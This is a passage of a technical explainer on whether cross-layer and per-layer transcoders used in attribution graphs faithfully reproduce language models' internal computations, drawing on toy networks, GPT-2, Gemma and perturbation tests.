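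He and colleagues found a similar limit when they left one of their network's four units unrecorded. Networks with very different internal organisation then produced identical recordings. Transcoder training also relies on partial information, since it uses the MLP's input and output but not the neurons in between. In a related network with two hidden units, He and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by directly setting the value of one of them.

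Matching every layer's output constrains a CLT less than a set of PLTs, because a CLT feature can write to the outputs of many later layers. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), a CLT can therefore replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps.

### Is faithfulness more than correct prediction?

Olah worries about wrong mechanisms partly because they may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, as the datapoint feature does. Georg Lange, who co-wrote the paper on cross-layer transcoders, argued in an online discussion of the work that this is not the only reason to care about them. A replacement model could predict the original's behaviour even on text unlike its training data and still be unfaithful. Lange's example is two models that have both learned to multiply any two numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and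 the other by the method taught in school. They agree on every input, but their internal circuits are different.

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position, close to the one Lange rejects, that several incompatible explanations can be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model. They compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They also describe a dispute over a method for locating a model's internal variables. Critics argued that the method could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied in part that people could still use its explanations to predict and control the model's behaviour.

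Which position is right depends on what the explanation is for. The difference between Lange's two multipliers matters if researchers want to change the model, but not if they only want to predict its output. Stopping repeated addition one step early turns 7 × 12 into 77, while dropping a partial product from the school method gives 14 or 70. The mechanism also matters for some questions that aren't about outputs. He and colleagues give the example of testing for machine consciousness by checking whether a system has the internal organisation that a scientific theory associates with experience.

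The predictive view and Lange's view mostly agree about today's transcoders. The datapoint feature fails under both, since it has the wrong mechanism and gives wrong answers on unfamiliar combinations of inputs. On the predictive view, a replacement model would pass if it kept matching the original on enough unusual text. On Lange's view, that test could reveal a wrong mechanism but never confirm the right one, so researchers would also have to compare what happens inside the two models.

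## Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps that the original model takes?

Anthropic's researchers chose CLTs partly because PLTs represent the same concept again at layer after layer. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". The PLT graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph has Copenhagen features only at layer 1, because a feature there can write to all later layers. Merging such chains is an important reason CLT graphs have shorter paths (an average of 2.3 edges, against 3.7 for PLT graphs, on a prompt of this kind).

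Short paths are easier to read and less likely to be interrupted by a missing feature. If the PLTs lacked one of the seven Copenhagen features, the reader could not trace the path back past that point.

Merging the copies is accurate if the layers do one job together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel and each compute part of the same feature. They call this cross-layer superposition. Crosscoders, the broader family that includes CLTs, are sparse networks that read from or write to several layers, so they can represent this joint work as one feature. Lindsey and colleagues proposed using such features to simplify circuits, but warned that the resulting causal description would probably differ from the model's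 own.

In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. They leave open whether the original model does, because the evidence for the back-and-forth comes from PLTs, which are also substitutes for the model's own components.

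### A two-step network that a CLT explains in one step

To remove the "if", researchers need a network whose steps they already know. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, by Georg Lange and three co-authors, uses a network that they built by hand. It computes

$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d)$$

where each input is +1 (true) or −1 (false). The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

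$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1. If it is the other way round, $f$ is 1. If they are equal, both are zero. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i = 2 - 1 = 1$ and the expression is true. On (1, −1, 1, 1), only $e$ is 1, so $i$ is 0. The four inputs, the four intermediate values and the answer each have their own direction in the residual stream, so the second layer can only compute the answer by reading what the first layer wrote.

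Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reconstructed both layers perfectly with an average of about two active features per input. All the active features were in the first layer, and they also wrote the second layer's output.

To do this, the CLT had to learn different features from the network's own four neurons. Giving those neurons extra decoder vectors would not have been enough, because no weighted sum of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ equals 1 when both XORs are true and 0 in the other cases. The CLT learned eight features, which together form a lookup table from inputs to answers. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, which a feature can do in a single step. For example, $a - b + c - d$ equals 4 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and at most 2 on every other input, so a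 feature that computes this sum with a threshold of 3 activates on that input alone. The other four features each detect that one of the XORs is false.

A set of PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly and recovered the intermediate step. The second-layer transcoder reads only the directions of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and activates only on the four true inputs, as the original neuron does.

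Output agreement, FVU and the graph scores are the same for both substitutes. Neither makes any error, so there are no error nodes, and the replacement and completeness scores are both 1. Comparing activations after every layer does not distinguish them either, since the CLT matches the original at both layers. Intervening between the layers does. Suppose we set $e$ to zero on the input (1, −1, 1, −1). The original's second layer now receives a sum of 1 instead of 2, and its answer changes to false. The CLT's features have already read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, so they still write "true".

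Lange and colleagues use the same idea to distinguish multi-step circuits from cross-layer superposition. In cross-layer superposition, the later layer can do its part of the computation without the earlier layer's output, so blocking the connection between them shouldn't destroy the behaviour. In the Boolean network, blocking it breaks the computation. Removing a neuron isn't enough to tell the two apart, because the output would suffer in both cases.

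When Lange and colleagues published the work online, a reader objected that a single MLP layer can compute this Boolean function, so it might not matter that the CLT used one. Lange replied that a one-layer account cannot be faithful to a network that takes two steps, and that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the model solved the task. That is a good answer if the goal is to describe this network. A shortcut also matters to anyone who only wants predictions, because it may fail on inputs other than the 16. On the input (0.7, −0.7, 0.7, −0.7), the original gives $e = g = 0.4$, while the hand-made feature above, which has a threshold of 3, receives only 2.8 and stays off. The trained features may fail on different inputs.

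### Why extra decoder vectors are cheap

The CLT's training objective explains why it learned the shortcut. In the usual sparsity penalty, each feature contributes $\tanh(c\,\lVert W\rVert\,a)$, where $a$ is its activation, $c$ is a constant and $\lVert W\rVert$ is the Euclidean norm of its concatenated decoder vectors.

Suppose a feature writes to $N$ layers with a decoder vector of length $r$ for each. The length of the joined vector is

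$$\lVert W \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = \sqrt{N}\,r$$

Where tanh is roughly linear, the cross-layer feature has $\sqrt{N}$ times the penalty of a feature that writes to one layer. If $N$ separate features each wrote to one layer with the same strength, their lengths would add up to $N r$, so their total penalty would be $N$ times that of one such feature. For nine layers, the cross-layer feature has 3 times the penalty of a single-layer feature, and the nine separate features together have 9 times.

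Tanh makes the discount larger for strongly active features, because it levels off at 1. If $c\,r\,a = 1$, a feature writing to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. Writing to four layers raises the penalty to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, while four separate features have a total penalty of about 3.05. Writing to three extra layers therefore adds 0.20 to the CLT's penalty, compared with 2.28 for three extra features.

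When the number of active features is fixed, a feature is not penalized for having extra decoder vectors. In the version by Zhuo and colleagues, they may even help, because a feature with a longer joined decoder vector ranks higher, other things being equal.

A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function, but the sparsity penalty applies only to active features, so a larger lookup table is not penalized for its size. In the Boolean example, the four features for the true inputs are never active together, so the penalty is no higher with four of them than with one.

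The number of features in a CLT limits how far it can replace steps with a lookup table. For a toy problem with $k$ XORs joined by ANDs, a table with one feature for each input that makes the output true needs $2^k$ features. That is 4 features for $k = 2$ but over a million for $k = 20$, where the two-step network needs only 41 neurons. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup shortcuts may not be feasible in larger problems, and that a CLT might then have to learn the steps. Language models probably fall between problems small enough for a full table and problems where lookup isn't feasible. Their computations have far too many inputs for a complete table, but a CLT has millions of features and can reduce the number of active ones by tabulating common cases.

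### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody knows the true circuits of a whole language model, so Lange and colleagues tested two predictions of their argument. If CLTs move computation into early features, more features should be active in the early layers, and more of the attribution should start there.

For the first test, Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 features per layer. They aimed for 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer's L0 was often more than three times that of later layers, and the late layers were especially sparse. In the PLTs, L0 was similar at every layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, adding together the losses of all layers, so the only important difference was whether features could write to later layers. The comparison therefore rules out the explanation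 that the CLT's L0 is uneven just because GPT-2's early activations are harder to describe sparsely.

Uneven L0 across layers does not establish that the CLT skips steps. A CLT that correctly merged the seven Copenhagen features into one would also have more active features in early layers and fewer in later ones. CLTs are meant to record each feature once, which makes L0 uneven, so L0 can't be used to distinguish good merging from bad.

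The second test used Gemma 2 2B, with an existing CLT and Google's existing PLTs. Lange and colleagues built attribution graphs for 60 prompts (45 according to the plot's caption), which included memorised passages, prompts they wrote themselves, and sentences from the web. For each graph, they added up the positive edges from features in the first layer, then the first two layers, and so on. With PLTs, the total grew roughly linearly with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

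The difference is large, but the method exaggerates it. An edge from a CLT feature combines everything the feature writes at all later layers, and the method counts all of it as coming from the layer where the feature reads. A layer-1 feature's contribution therefore counts as coming from layer 1 even if the feature writes mostly at layer 20. The two sets of transcoders also came from different projects and, unlike the GPT-2 ones, were not matched for size, sparsity or training text.

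CLTs do not always push the computation into the earliest layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with 49,152 features per layer and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. The features were most concentrated in the later layers, and the one with the strongest edge to the answer "18" was in layer 8.

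That graph covers only one prompt, but the comparison is useful because earlier work on GPT-2's neurons had already shown how the model handles this task. The original neurons respond systematically to the starting year, suppressing smaller numbers and promoting larger ones. In contrast, some CLT features promote large numbers regardless of the starting year, and one affects the answer only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire's CLT had learned something closer to a set of special cases than a general rule, even though it had not moved the computation to the first layers. The pressure towards lookup tables comes from sparsity, so it affects PLTs too, but with cross-layer decoders a table can also span several layers.

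CLT graphs also include some intermediate steps, such as the "Texas" feature between "Dallas" and "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same step in Gemma 2 2B, along with direct "shortcut" paths from Dallas to Austin. Models may well use both routes. But a direct path in a CLT graph could come from the model or from the CLT's bias toward short paths, and we can't tell which from the graph alone.

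### The MIT licence

Lange and colleagues also compared the two kinds of transcoder on a passage that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. The MIT licence, a standard notice attached to free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and they examined how the model predicts "sell".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features together bring the probability of "sell" close to 100%. Features in one group promote any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". Features in the other activate on lists of present-tense verbs and promote more present-tense verbs. The first group receives input from features that detect "and/or" and the context of a software licence, and directly from some of the words in the licence. On this account, the model uses general knowledge of English plus a small memorised correction.

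The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell", and another that activates on exactly the commas in this list. But both get most of their input from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active nearly all the time. Lange and colleagues found nothing corresponding to the verb-list features. If the graph is right, the model has memorised the passage and looks up the next word.

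The two accounts lead to different predictions about a licence the model has never seen, because a general rule about verb lists should also apply there. Lange and colleagues wrote a fictional licence with its own list of present-tense verbs. The same PLT features were active on it, and reversing them moderately shifted the predictions to words such as "publishing" and "printing". On the real licence, the same change made the model write "selling".

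They also tested the verb-list features on 20 new prompts containing such lists and 20 without. The features activated in the expected places on 11 of the 20 lists and on none of the prompts without lists. The features are therefore not specific to the MIT licence, but "lists of present-tense verbs" describes them only partly, since they missed nine lists.

These experiments are strong evidence that Gemma has a general direction for the form of a verb and that the CLT has no feature for it. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally arrives at "sell". Reversing features near the output that favour "sell" over "selling" will change the verb's form whatever the model did in earlier layers. Showing that the verb-list features are a real intermediate step would require blocking the connection between the layers that supply them and the layers that use them. Lange and colleagues recommend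 this as the cleanest test, and ran it on the Boolean network but not on Gemma.

### Which transcoder is wrong?

If the model's true circuit is unknown, a disagreement between a CLT and a PLT doesn't show which one is wrong. Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma may use a shallow lookup for the licence. In that case, the CLT would be right, and the PLT would show intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't take.

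PLTs could add steps that the original model doesn't take. A PLT feature can write only to one layer, so if several layers compute one feature in parallel, the PLTs have to represent it as several features. Each layer reads what the earlier ones wrote, so the graph is likely to show these features as a chain, with each one activating the next, even though they may be a single step in the original model. This could partly explain the Copenhagen and Denmark chain.

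A reader also pointed out in the online discussion that the licence case may show only that this CLT missed one feature. Lange replied that CLTs miss such features because of their training objective, and that the group was working on more cases. One example isn't enough to tell a chance omission from a systematic bias. Training several CLTs of different sizes on Gemma would help, since a chance omission should disappear in some of them. Lange also said that CLTs fail on memorised sequences for reasons the group couldn't yet explain. If so, the licence case is weak evidence of how they behave on ordinary text.

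The Boolean network is strong evidence that a CLT can merge two real steps into one with no loss of accuracy, and that the sparsity penalty can favour this. How often this happens in language models is still unknown. The GPT-2 and Gemma measurements are consistent with the theory, but also with a CLT that merges only what belongs together.

A CLT graph can still be useful for forming hypotheses, as long as readers don't take a missing intermediate feature as evidence that the model has no intermediate step. Lange and colleagues suggest comparing CLT graphs with PLT graphs for the same prompt, and looking for layers where the CLT has almost no active features but the original model's neurons are clearly active.

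### Changing how CLTs train

Replacing CLTs with PLTs would remove the cross-layer shortcuts, but it would also bring back the long chains. PLTs also do worse on the standard measures. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores on GPT-2 small, even with about the same number of parameters, although the gap was not dramatic. Lange and colleagues therefore suggest several ways to keep cross-layer features while making shortcuts harder to learn, but they had not tested any of them at publication.

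The change they consider most promising is to penalize each layer separately. The penalty would use the sum of the decoder vector's lengths at each layer instead of the length of the joined vector, so writing to $N$ layers would increase it by a factor of about $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. Lindsey and colleagues had already used the summed version before the CLT papers, in all their 2024 crosscoder experiments, though they noted that the joined version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and total L0.

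A reader of the online article had already tried the summed version on CLTs for Qwen 3. It barely changed how unevenly L0 was spread across layers, and it widened the range of decoder norms, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

The tanh may be the reason for the disappointing result. In the earlier example, the penalty for writing to four layers was $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ with the joined vector, and it is $\tanh(4) \approx 1.00$ with the summed lengths. Summing the lengths doubles the tanh's argument, but the penalty barely changes because the tanh has already levelled off. Applying a separate tanh to each layer and adding the results would give a penalty of 3.05, the same as for four separate features. This would substantially penalize each layer, but the Qwen 3 trial did not test it.

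Crosscoders that compare two models give some support to this explanation. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that penalizing the sum of the two models' separate decoder lengths leads to features that belong mostly to one model, whereas penalizing their joint length does not. The penalty had no tanh, so it did not level off. Whether the same would happen with layers is an open question.

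A penalty on large differences in L0 between layers would push features out of the early layers. Lange and colleagues warn that it could also create spurious features at layers that do very little.

Zhuo and colleagues' Cross-Layer TopK trains with a fixed L0 budget that can move between layers. It gives 12 to 14 features to most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak at layer 16, so its features don't concentrate in the first layers as the GPT-2 CLT's did. But layer 3 gets 13.8 features, far more than its low reconstruction error would justify. Zhuo and colleagues explain this with Lange's argument that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. The last layer gets 0.9, because features from earlier layers help reconstruct its output.

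Per-Layer TopK removes the imbalance by giving every layer the same number of active features. It reconstructed the last nine layers better than Cross-Layer TopK did and all earlier layers worse. Equal numbers would not guarantee that a CLT follows the model's steps, since a feature at layer 3 could still write layer 20's output directly while unrelated features make up the required number in the layers between.

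If each feature could write only to the next five layers, for example, this would rule out the longest shortcuts and greatly reduce the compute needed for training. In an 80-layer model, each position in the dictionary would need about 400 decoder vectors across all layers instead of 3,240. Lindsey and colleagues tried a similar restriction on crosscoders in 2024. The loss changed steadily as the window widened from one layer to the whole model, so no narrow window gave most of the benefit. They measured only the loss, so the experiment didn't show whether shorter windows make circuits more faithful. A window also can't prevent shortcuts between neighbouring layers. The Boolean network has only two layers, so any window that lets features write to the next layer would still allow the CLT to skip the second step.

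Lange and colleagues also propose an extra training term that rewards features whose activations correlate with those of the original neurons at each layer. This addresses the problem most directly, because a CLT with no active features at a busy layer would score badly on the term. It would also discourage features that write to many layers, since they cannot closely match neurons, which each write to only one. But it could bring back polysemantic units.

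## Do the replacement and the original respond alike to perturbations?

The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained on their Boolean network reconstructed both layers perfectly, and only a change made between the layers could expose the missing step. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model by perturbing the original model and its replacement in the same way and comparing their responses.

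A replacement can match the original under small perturbations but not under large ones. Suppose the original is $|x|$ and the replacement is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, fitted near $x = 1$. Both return 1 at $x = 1$, and both return 1.1 after a small push to 1.1. But after a push to $-1$, the original returns 1 and the replacement returns 0. A researcher who only tried pushes smaller than 1 would conclude that the two functions were the same. Comparing their derivatives at $x = 1$, which amounts to an infinitely small push, would not distinguish them either.

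Because of the stored errors, the local replacement model matches the original before either is perturbed. Perturbation tests measure how far activations can move from their values on the prompt before the two models stop matching.

### Anthropic's test of the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues compared the 18-layer research model with its local replacement model in four steps.

1. They run both models on a prompt and record the undisturbed activations.
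2. They apply the same perturbation to both models at one token position. Attention patterns stay frozen in both. The replacement model also keeps its frozen normalisation and stored errors, but its features can respond, and features that were off can switch on.
3. At each later layer, they subtract the undisturbed activations from the new ones, which leaves the net effect of the perturbation in each model.
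4. They compare the two net effects by cosine similarity, which measures whether they point the same way, and by normalised squared error, which also depends on their size.

If we didn't subtract the unperturbed activations, almost any two models would seem to agree. Suppose the unperturbed activations are a vector of norm 100, and the perturbation adds 5 at right angles to it in the original and $-5$ in the replacement. The net effects are opposite, with a cosine similarity of $-1$, but the full vectors $(100, 5)$ and $(100, -5)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

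Ameisen and colleagues used three kinds of perturbation. The first adds a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. This vector is the direction the feature detects, so the replacement model is especially sensitive to it. The second adds a random direction, which the original model may hardly use. The third changes a feature at an earlier layer and lets the effect travel forward. They consider the third the most realistic, because the resulting disturbance is closest to one that could occur on ordinary text.

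The two measures are related. If the replacement's net effect is $r$ times as long as the original's, and the cosine similarity between them is $c$, the squared error divided by the squared length of the original's net effect is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

A replacement that did not respond at all would have $r = 0$ and an error of 1, so an error above 1 is worse than predicting no effect. This can happen even if the direction is mostly right. With a cosine of 0.8, the error is 0.4 if the two effects are equally long, and 1.8 if the replacement's is twice as long.

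### Agreement fades with depth

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. Two effects of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 would have a normalised error of 0.4. The cosine for the largest CLT, which has 10 million features, ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across perturbations and starting layers. A cosine of 0.8 means that 64% of the squared length of the replacement's response lies along the original's response, compared with only 36% at 0.6.

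The disagreement then compounded from layer to layer. Directions drifted apart gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues call the error in magnitude "catastrophic" after several layers. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, layer normalisation divides the stream by a number that grows with the stream's length, which dampens large disturbances. If a perturbation doubles that length from 10 to 20, the original model divides by about twice as much, and the next layer receives a vector of the usual size. The local replacement model still divides by the old number, so its next layer receives a vector twice as long.

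Larger CLTs matched the original model's responses to perturbations slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in magnitude. This is the most worrying result because reconstruction error, next-token agreement, feature interpretability and the graph scores all improved with size, so choosing a CLT by those measures would have meant choosing one that responded a little less faithfully. Ameisen and colleagues do not explain the trend. A larger CLT can have more features that each handle a special case, like Olah's datapoint feature. Such features could match the original model very well on ordinary text while responding wrongly to perturbations, but nobody has tested whether this is the cause.

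To compare PLTs and CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues scaled each perturbation of a layer-5 feature so that it changed layer 6 by a fixed proportion of its magnitude, because the normalised error depends heavily on the perturbation's size. The two had broadly similar cosine similarity. The PLTs had a lower normalised error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest PLTs the error grew slightly faster over the following layers, perhaps because the CLT's shorter paths give errors fewer chances to build up. The PLTs' advantage was smaller than one might have expected, given that they follow the original's layers one by one.

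A replacement model with a different mechanism can still pass the test if no perturbation is applied where the mechanisms differ, such as between the two layers of the Boolean network. Averaging over many intervention layers, as Ameisen and colleagues do, makes it likely that some perturbations are applied there, but a single skipped step could go unnoticed in the average if the other steps are faithful. Freezing attention in both models also keeps the test from detecting differences in where the heads would have attended after the perturbation.

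### Does influence predict the effect of an ablation?

Other experiments test the attribution graph. If influence measures how much one node matters to another, ablating a high-influence source should affect the target more than ablating a low-influence one.

In this test, influence predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or activations did. To test effects on other features, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature on 20 prompts and measured the absolute change in every downstream feature's activation, relative to its original activation. The Spearman correlation between influence and this change averaged 0.72 across the prompts.

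A Spearman correlation compares rankings. Suppose a graph gives four source features influences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 on some target, and ablating them changes the target by 40%, 60%, 2% and 5%. The graph has the first two in the wrong order, and also the last two, so the correlation is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if every change were ten times smaller, because only the order of the changes affects it, not their size.

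A faithful graph can lose points on this test because influence ignores signs. For example, a target with inputs of +10 and −9 has an activation of 1. The first input has the higher influence, 10/19 against 9/19. But ablating it switches the target off, a change of 100%, while ablating the second raises the target to 10, a change of 900%. Ranking the ablations by influence therefore puts them in the wrong order, even though both edges are exactly right.

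A CLT feature writes to many layers, so ablating it by subtracting its decoder vectors one layer at a time during a run could count the same effect twice. Removing its contribution at layer 2, for example, may already change what the original MLP does at layer 3. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They calculate in advance what the MLP outputs would be without the feature, hold the MLPs to those values over a short range of layers, and let the model run on from there. For the 0.72 figure, the range covered the feature's own layer and the next two, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

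Another method, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so that they can react to the change. This captures more of the consequences, but only through the transcoder's own features, and errors build up each time the transcoder encodes and decodes the residual stream. It is therefore less useful for checking whether the transcoder is right.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, ran a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text in four denoising steps. The model has separate streams for image and text, and they trained PLTs for both. A PLT feature writes to a single layer, so they could subtract its contribution there and let the rest of the original model, including attention, respond. They point out that ablating features in the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition, since the graph came from that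 model.

Each of the 86 graphs explains one feature. The test covered all 870 ordered pairs of the 30 most influential features in each graph. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs explaining image features and 0.55 for those explaining text features, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The medians for image features were 0.64 and 0.57 on two other image generators, compared with 0.69 on FLUX.1[schnell].

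Mazur and colleagues call their correlation of 0.68 comparable with Anthropic's 0.72, though their test is arguably harder because, unlike Anthropic's, it lets every later layer react to an ablation. Part of the shortfall also comes from unfinished graphs. Computing a full graph for an image takes too long, so they stop after a fixed number of steps. On 30 targets, raising the limit from 500 to 1,500 steps increased the correlation from 0.66 to 0.69.

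The graphs are also a much better guide to the strongest connections than to the rest, which the correlation does not show. Pearson correlation, which depends more on the largest values, had a median of 0.78 for image features and 0.76 for text features. Among pairs with middling or low influence, two with the same influence could have effects that differed tenfold or more. The 86 targets come from the paper's own case studies, so they are not a random sample of features.

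### Why direct edges almost always pass

Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and writes in the direction $(1, 0)$, and a later target feature has the encoder vector $(1.5, 3)$. The edge between them has weight $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. If a researcher tests the edge by ablating the source, this removes $(2, 0)$ from the residual stream, and the target's input falls by $2 \times 1.5 = 3$.

Steering a source feature to test a direct edge repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The source and target vectors both come from the transcoder, and with attention frozen the residual stream carries one to the other linearly, so two random vectors would pass the same test. Ameisen and colleagues say that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct edges, and that confirmation is guaranteed if the patching range extends to the target's layer. With a shorter range, the original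 MLPs between the end of the range and the target can still respond and change the result.

Der and colleagues tested graphs that use sparse autoencoders and take edge weights from the language model's gradients. For each graph, they picked the 40 strongest edges between layers, pushed the residual stream by one unit along the source feature's direction at every token of a conversation turn, and measured the change in the target's input. Across 36,000 such pushes, the sign of the change matched the sign of the edge almost 100% of the time, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. Strong edges should pass this test because a gradient is by definition the response to a small push. The correlation between edge weights and effect sizes was more informative, and it fell as conversations grew from two turns to six. Der and colleagues attribute the drop to effects that a linear approximation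 leaves out.

Some of Anthropic's 0.72 correlation must come from direct edges too. A target that reads the residual stream inside the patching range receives only the source's direct effect, because the MLPs in between cannot respond. Later targets also receive effects that pass through the original model's MLPs. The correlation pools both kinds of source-target pair, so it probably overstates how well the graph predicts indirect effects.

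If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of token X, then suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. Evidence that the original model works this way has to come from changes in C and X, because the effect of suppressing A reaches them through the original model's own computation.

### Testing knock-on effects

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path works out the final digit through a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and another estimates the rough size of the sum. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the later features on the final-digit path all weakened, while the rough-size path stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, which is about the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. This fits the graph well, because disrupting a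 single shared computation would probably have made both digits wrong. However, reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6. The graph correctly separated the two paths but was not precise enough to predict the answer.

Hanna and Ameisen checked whether an effect was indirect by blocking the indirect routes. In their example about the person who handles financial records, the graph runs from "accountant" features to features that promote "an", and then to the output. A simpler account is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly. On prompts that a Qwen-3 model got right, setting the planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. On prompts that it got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

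They then repeated both interventions with all the other features frozen, so that only direct effects could reach the output. Setting the planning features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. So most of the influence of the "accountant" features passes through later features, as the graph shows. Because the experiment froze every other feature at once, it doesn't show that the "say an" features in particular carry it.

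Most of Anthropic's case studies use looser tests of their graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features together, try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect, then check whether other groups move in the expected direction. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the answer, so they set them to negative multiples of their normal values. In the acronym example, reversing the group for "say a word with A in second place" barely affected the output, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but an experimenter can also increase the strength until a hypothesis seems to hold.

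The case studies can succeed even though the general test finds that responses diverge after a few layers, because it is much easier to predict the direction in which a group of features will move than the full vector of changes at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues say that ideally the graph would predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer on any other feature, and that at present it does so reasonably well only a few layers downstream.

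### Do a feature's connections predict whether it will steer the model?

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary test of whether a feature's connections across many texts predict what happens when researchers change the feature.

The test started with two CLT features that were active when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. But suppressing one made the model answer "Red", and suppressing the other made no difference.

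To find where each feature sends its output, the researchers used a measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s\to t}$$

Here $V_{s\to t}$ is the fixed weight between the two features through the residual stream, without attention, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is. It is needed because millions of features share one stream, so many pairs have a large $V$ by accident. If two features are never active together, the fraction is zero, which removes the accidental link.

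The feature that made no difference fed features for the hexadecimal codes that computers use for colours. The other fed features for naming colours, one of which promotes the word "green". So the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, and suppressing the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, only one of which changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

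| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts and its TWERA connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual feature descriptions were barely better than guessing. The groups were chosen to be hard, with similar descriptions for the features in each, so labels may not usually be this uninformative. Adding the connections helped, though the right feature was still often far from the top. With only ten groups, the difference between 0.446 and 0.381 could easily shrink in a larger test. Still, the connections come from the replacement model and the steering effects from the original, so the improvement is some evidence that the replacement model's connections reflect the original's.

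### The rhyme experiment on open models

In a well-known perturbation experiment from the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at that newline. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model picks a rhyme first and then writes towards it.

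In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the same intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven pairings with publicly available CLTs. For each pairing, Jacopin gave the model a poem that stopped just before the last rhyme, then suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for a different one, at each token position in turn. The resulting curve resembled Anthropic's, flat except for one sharp peak.

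In six of the seven combinations, the peak was instead at the final token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, and in the other it was one token earlier. There was no effect at the newlines. The effect was big enough to change the text in only two combinations, where the probability of the injected word rose to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In another, the probability rose nearly fourfold but was still below one in a million.

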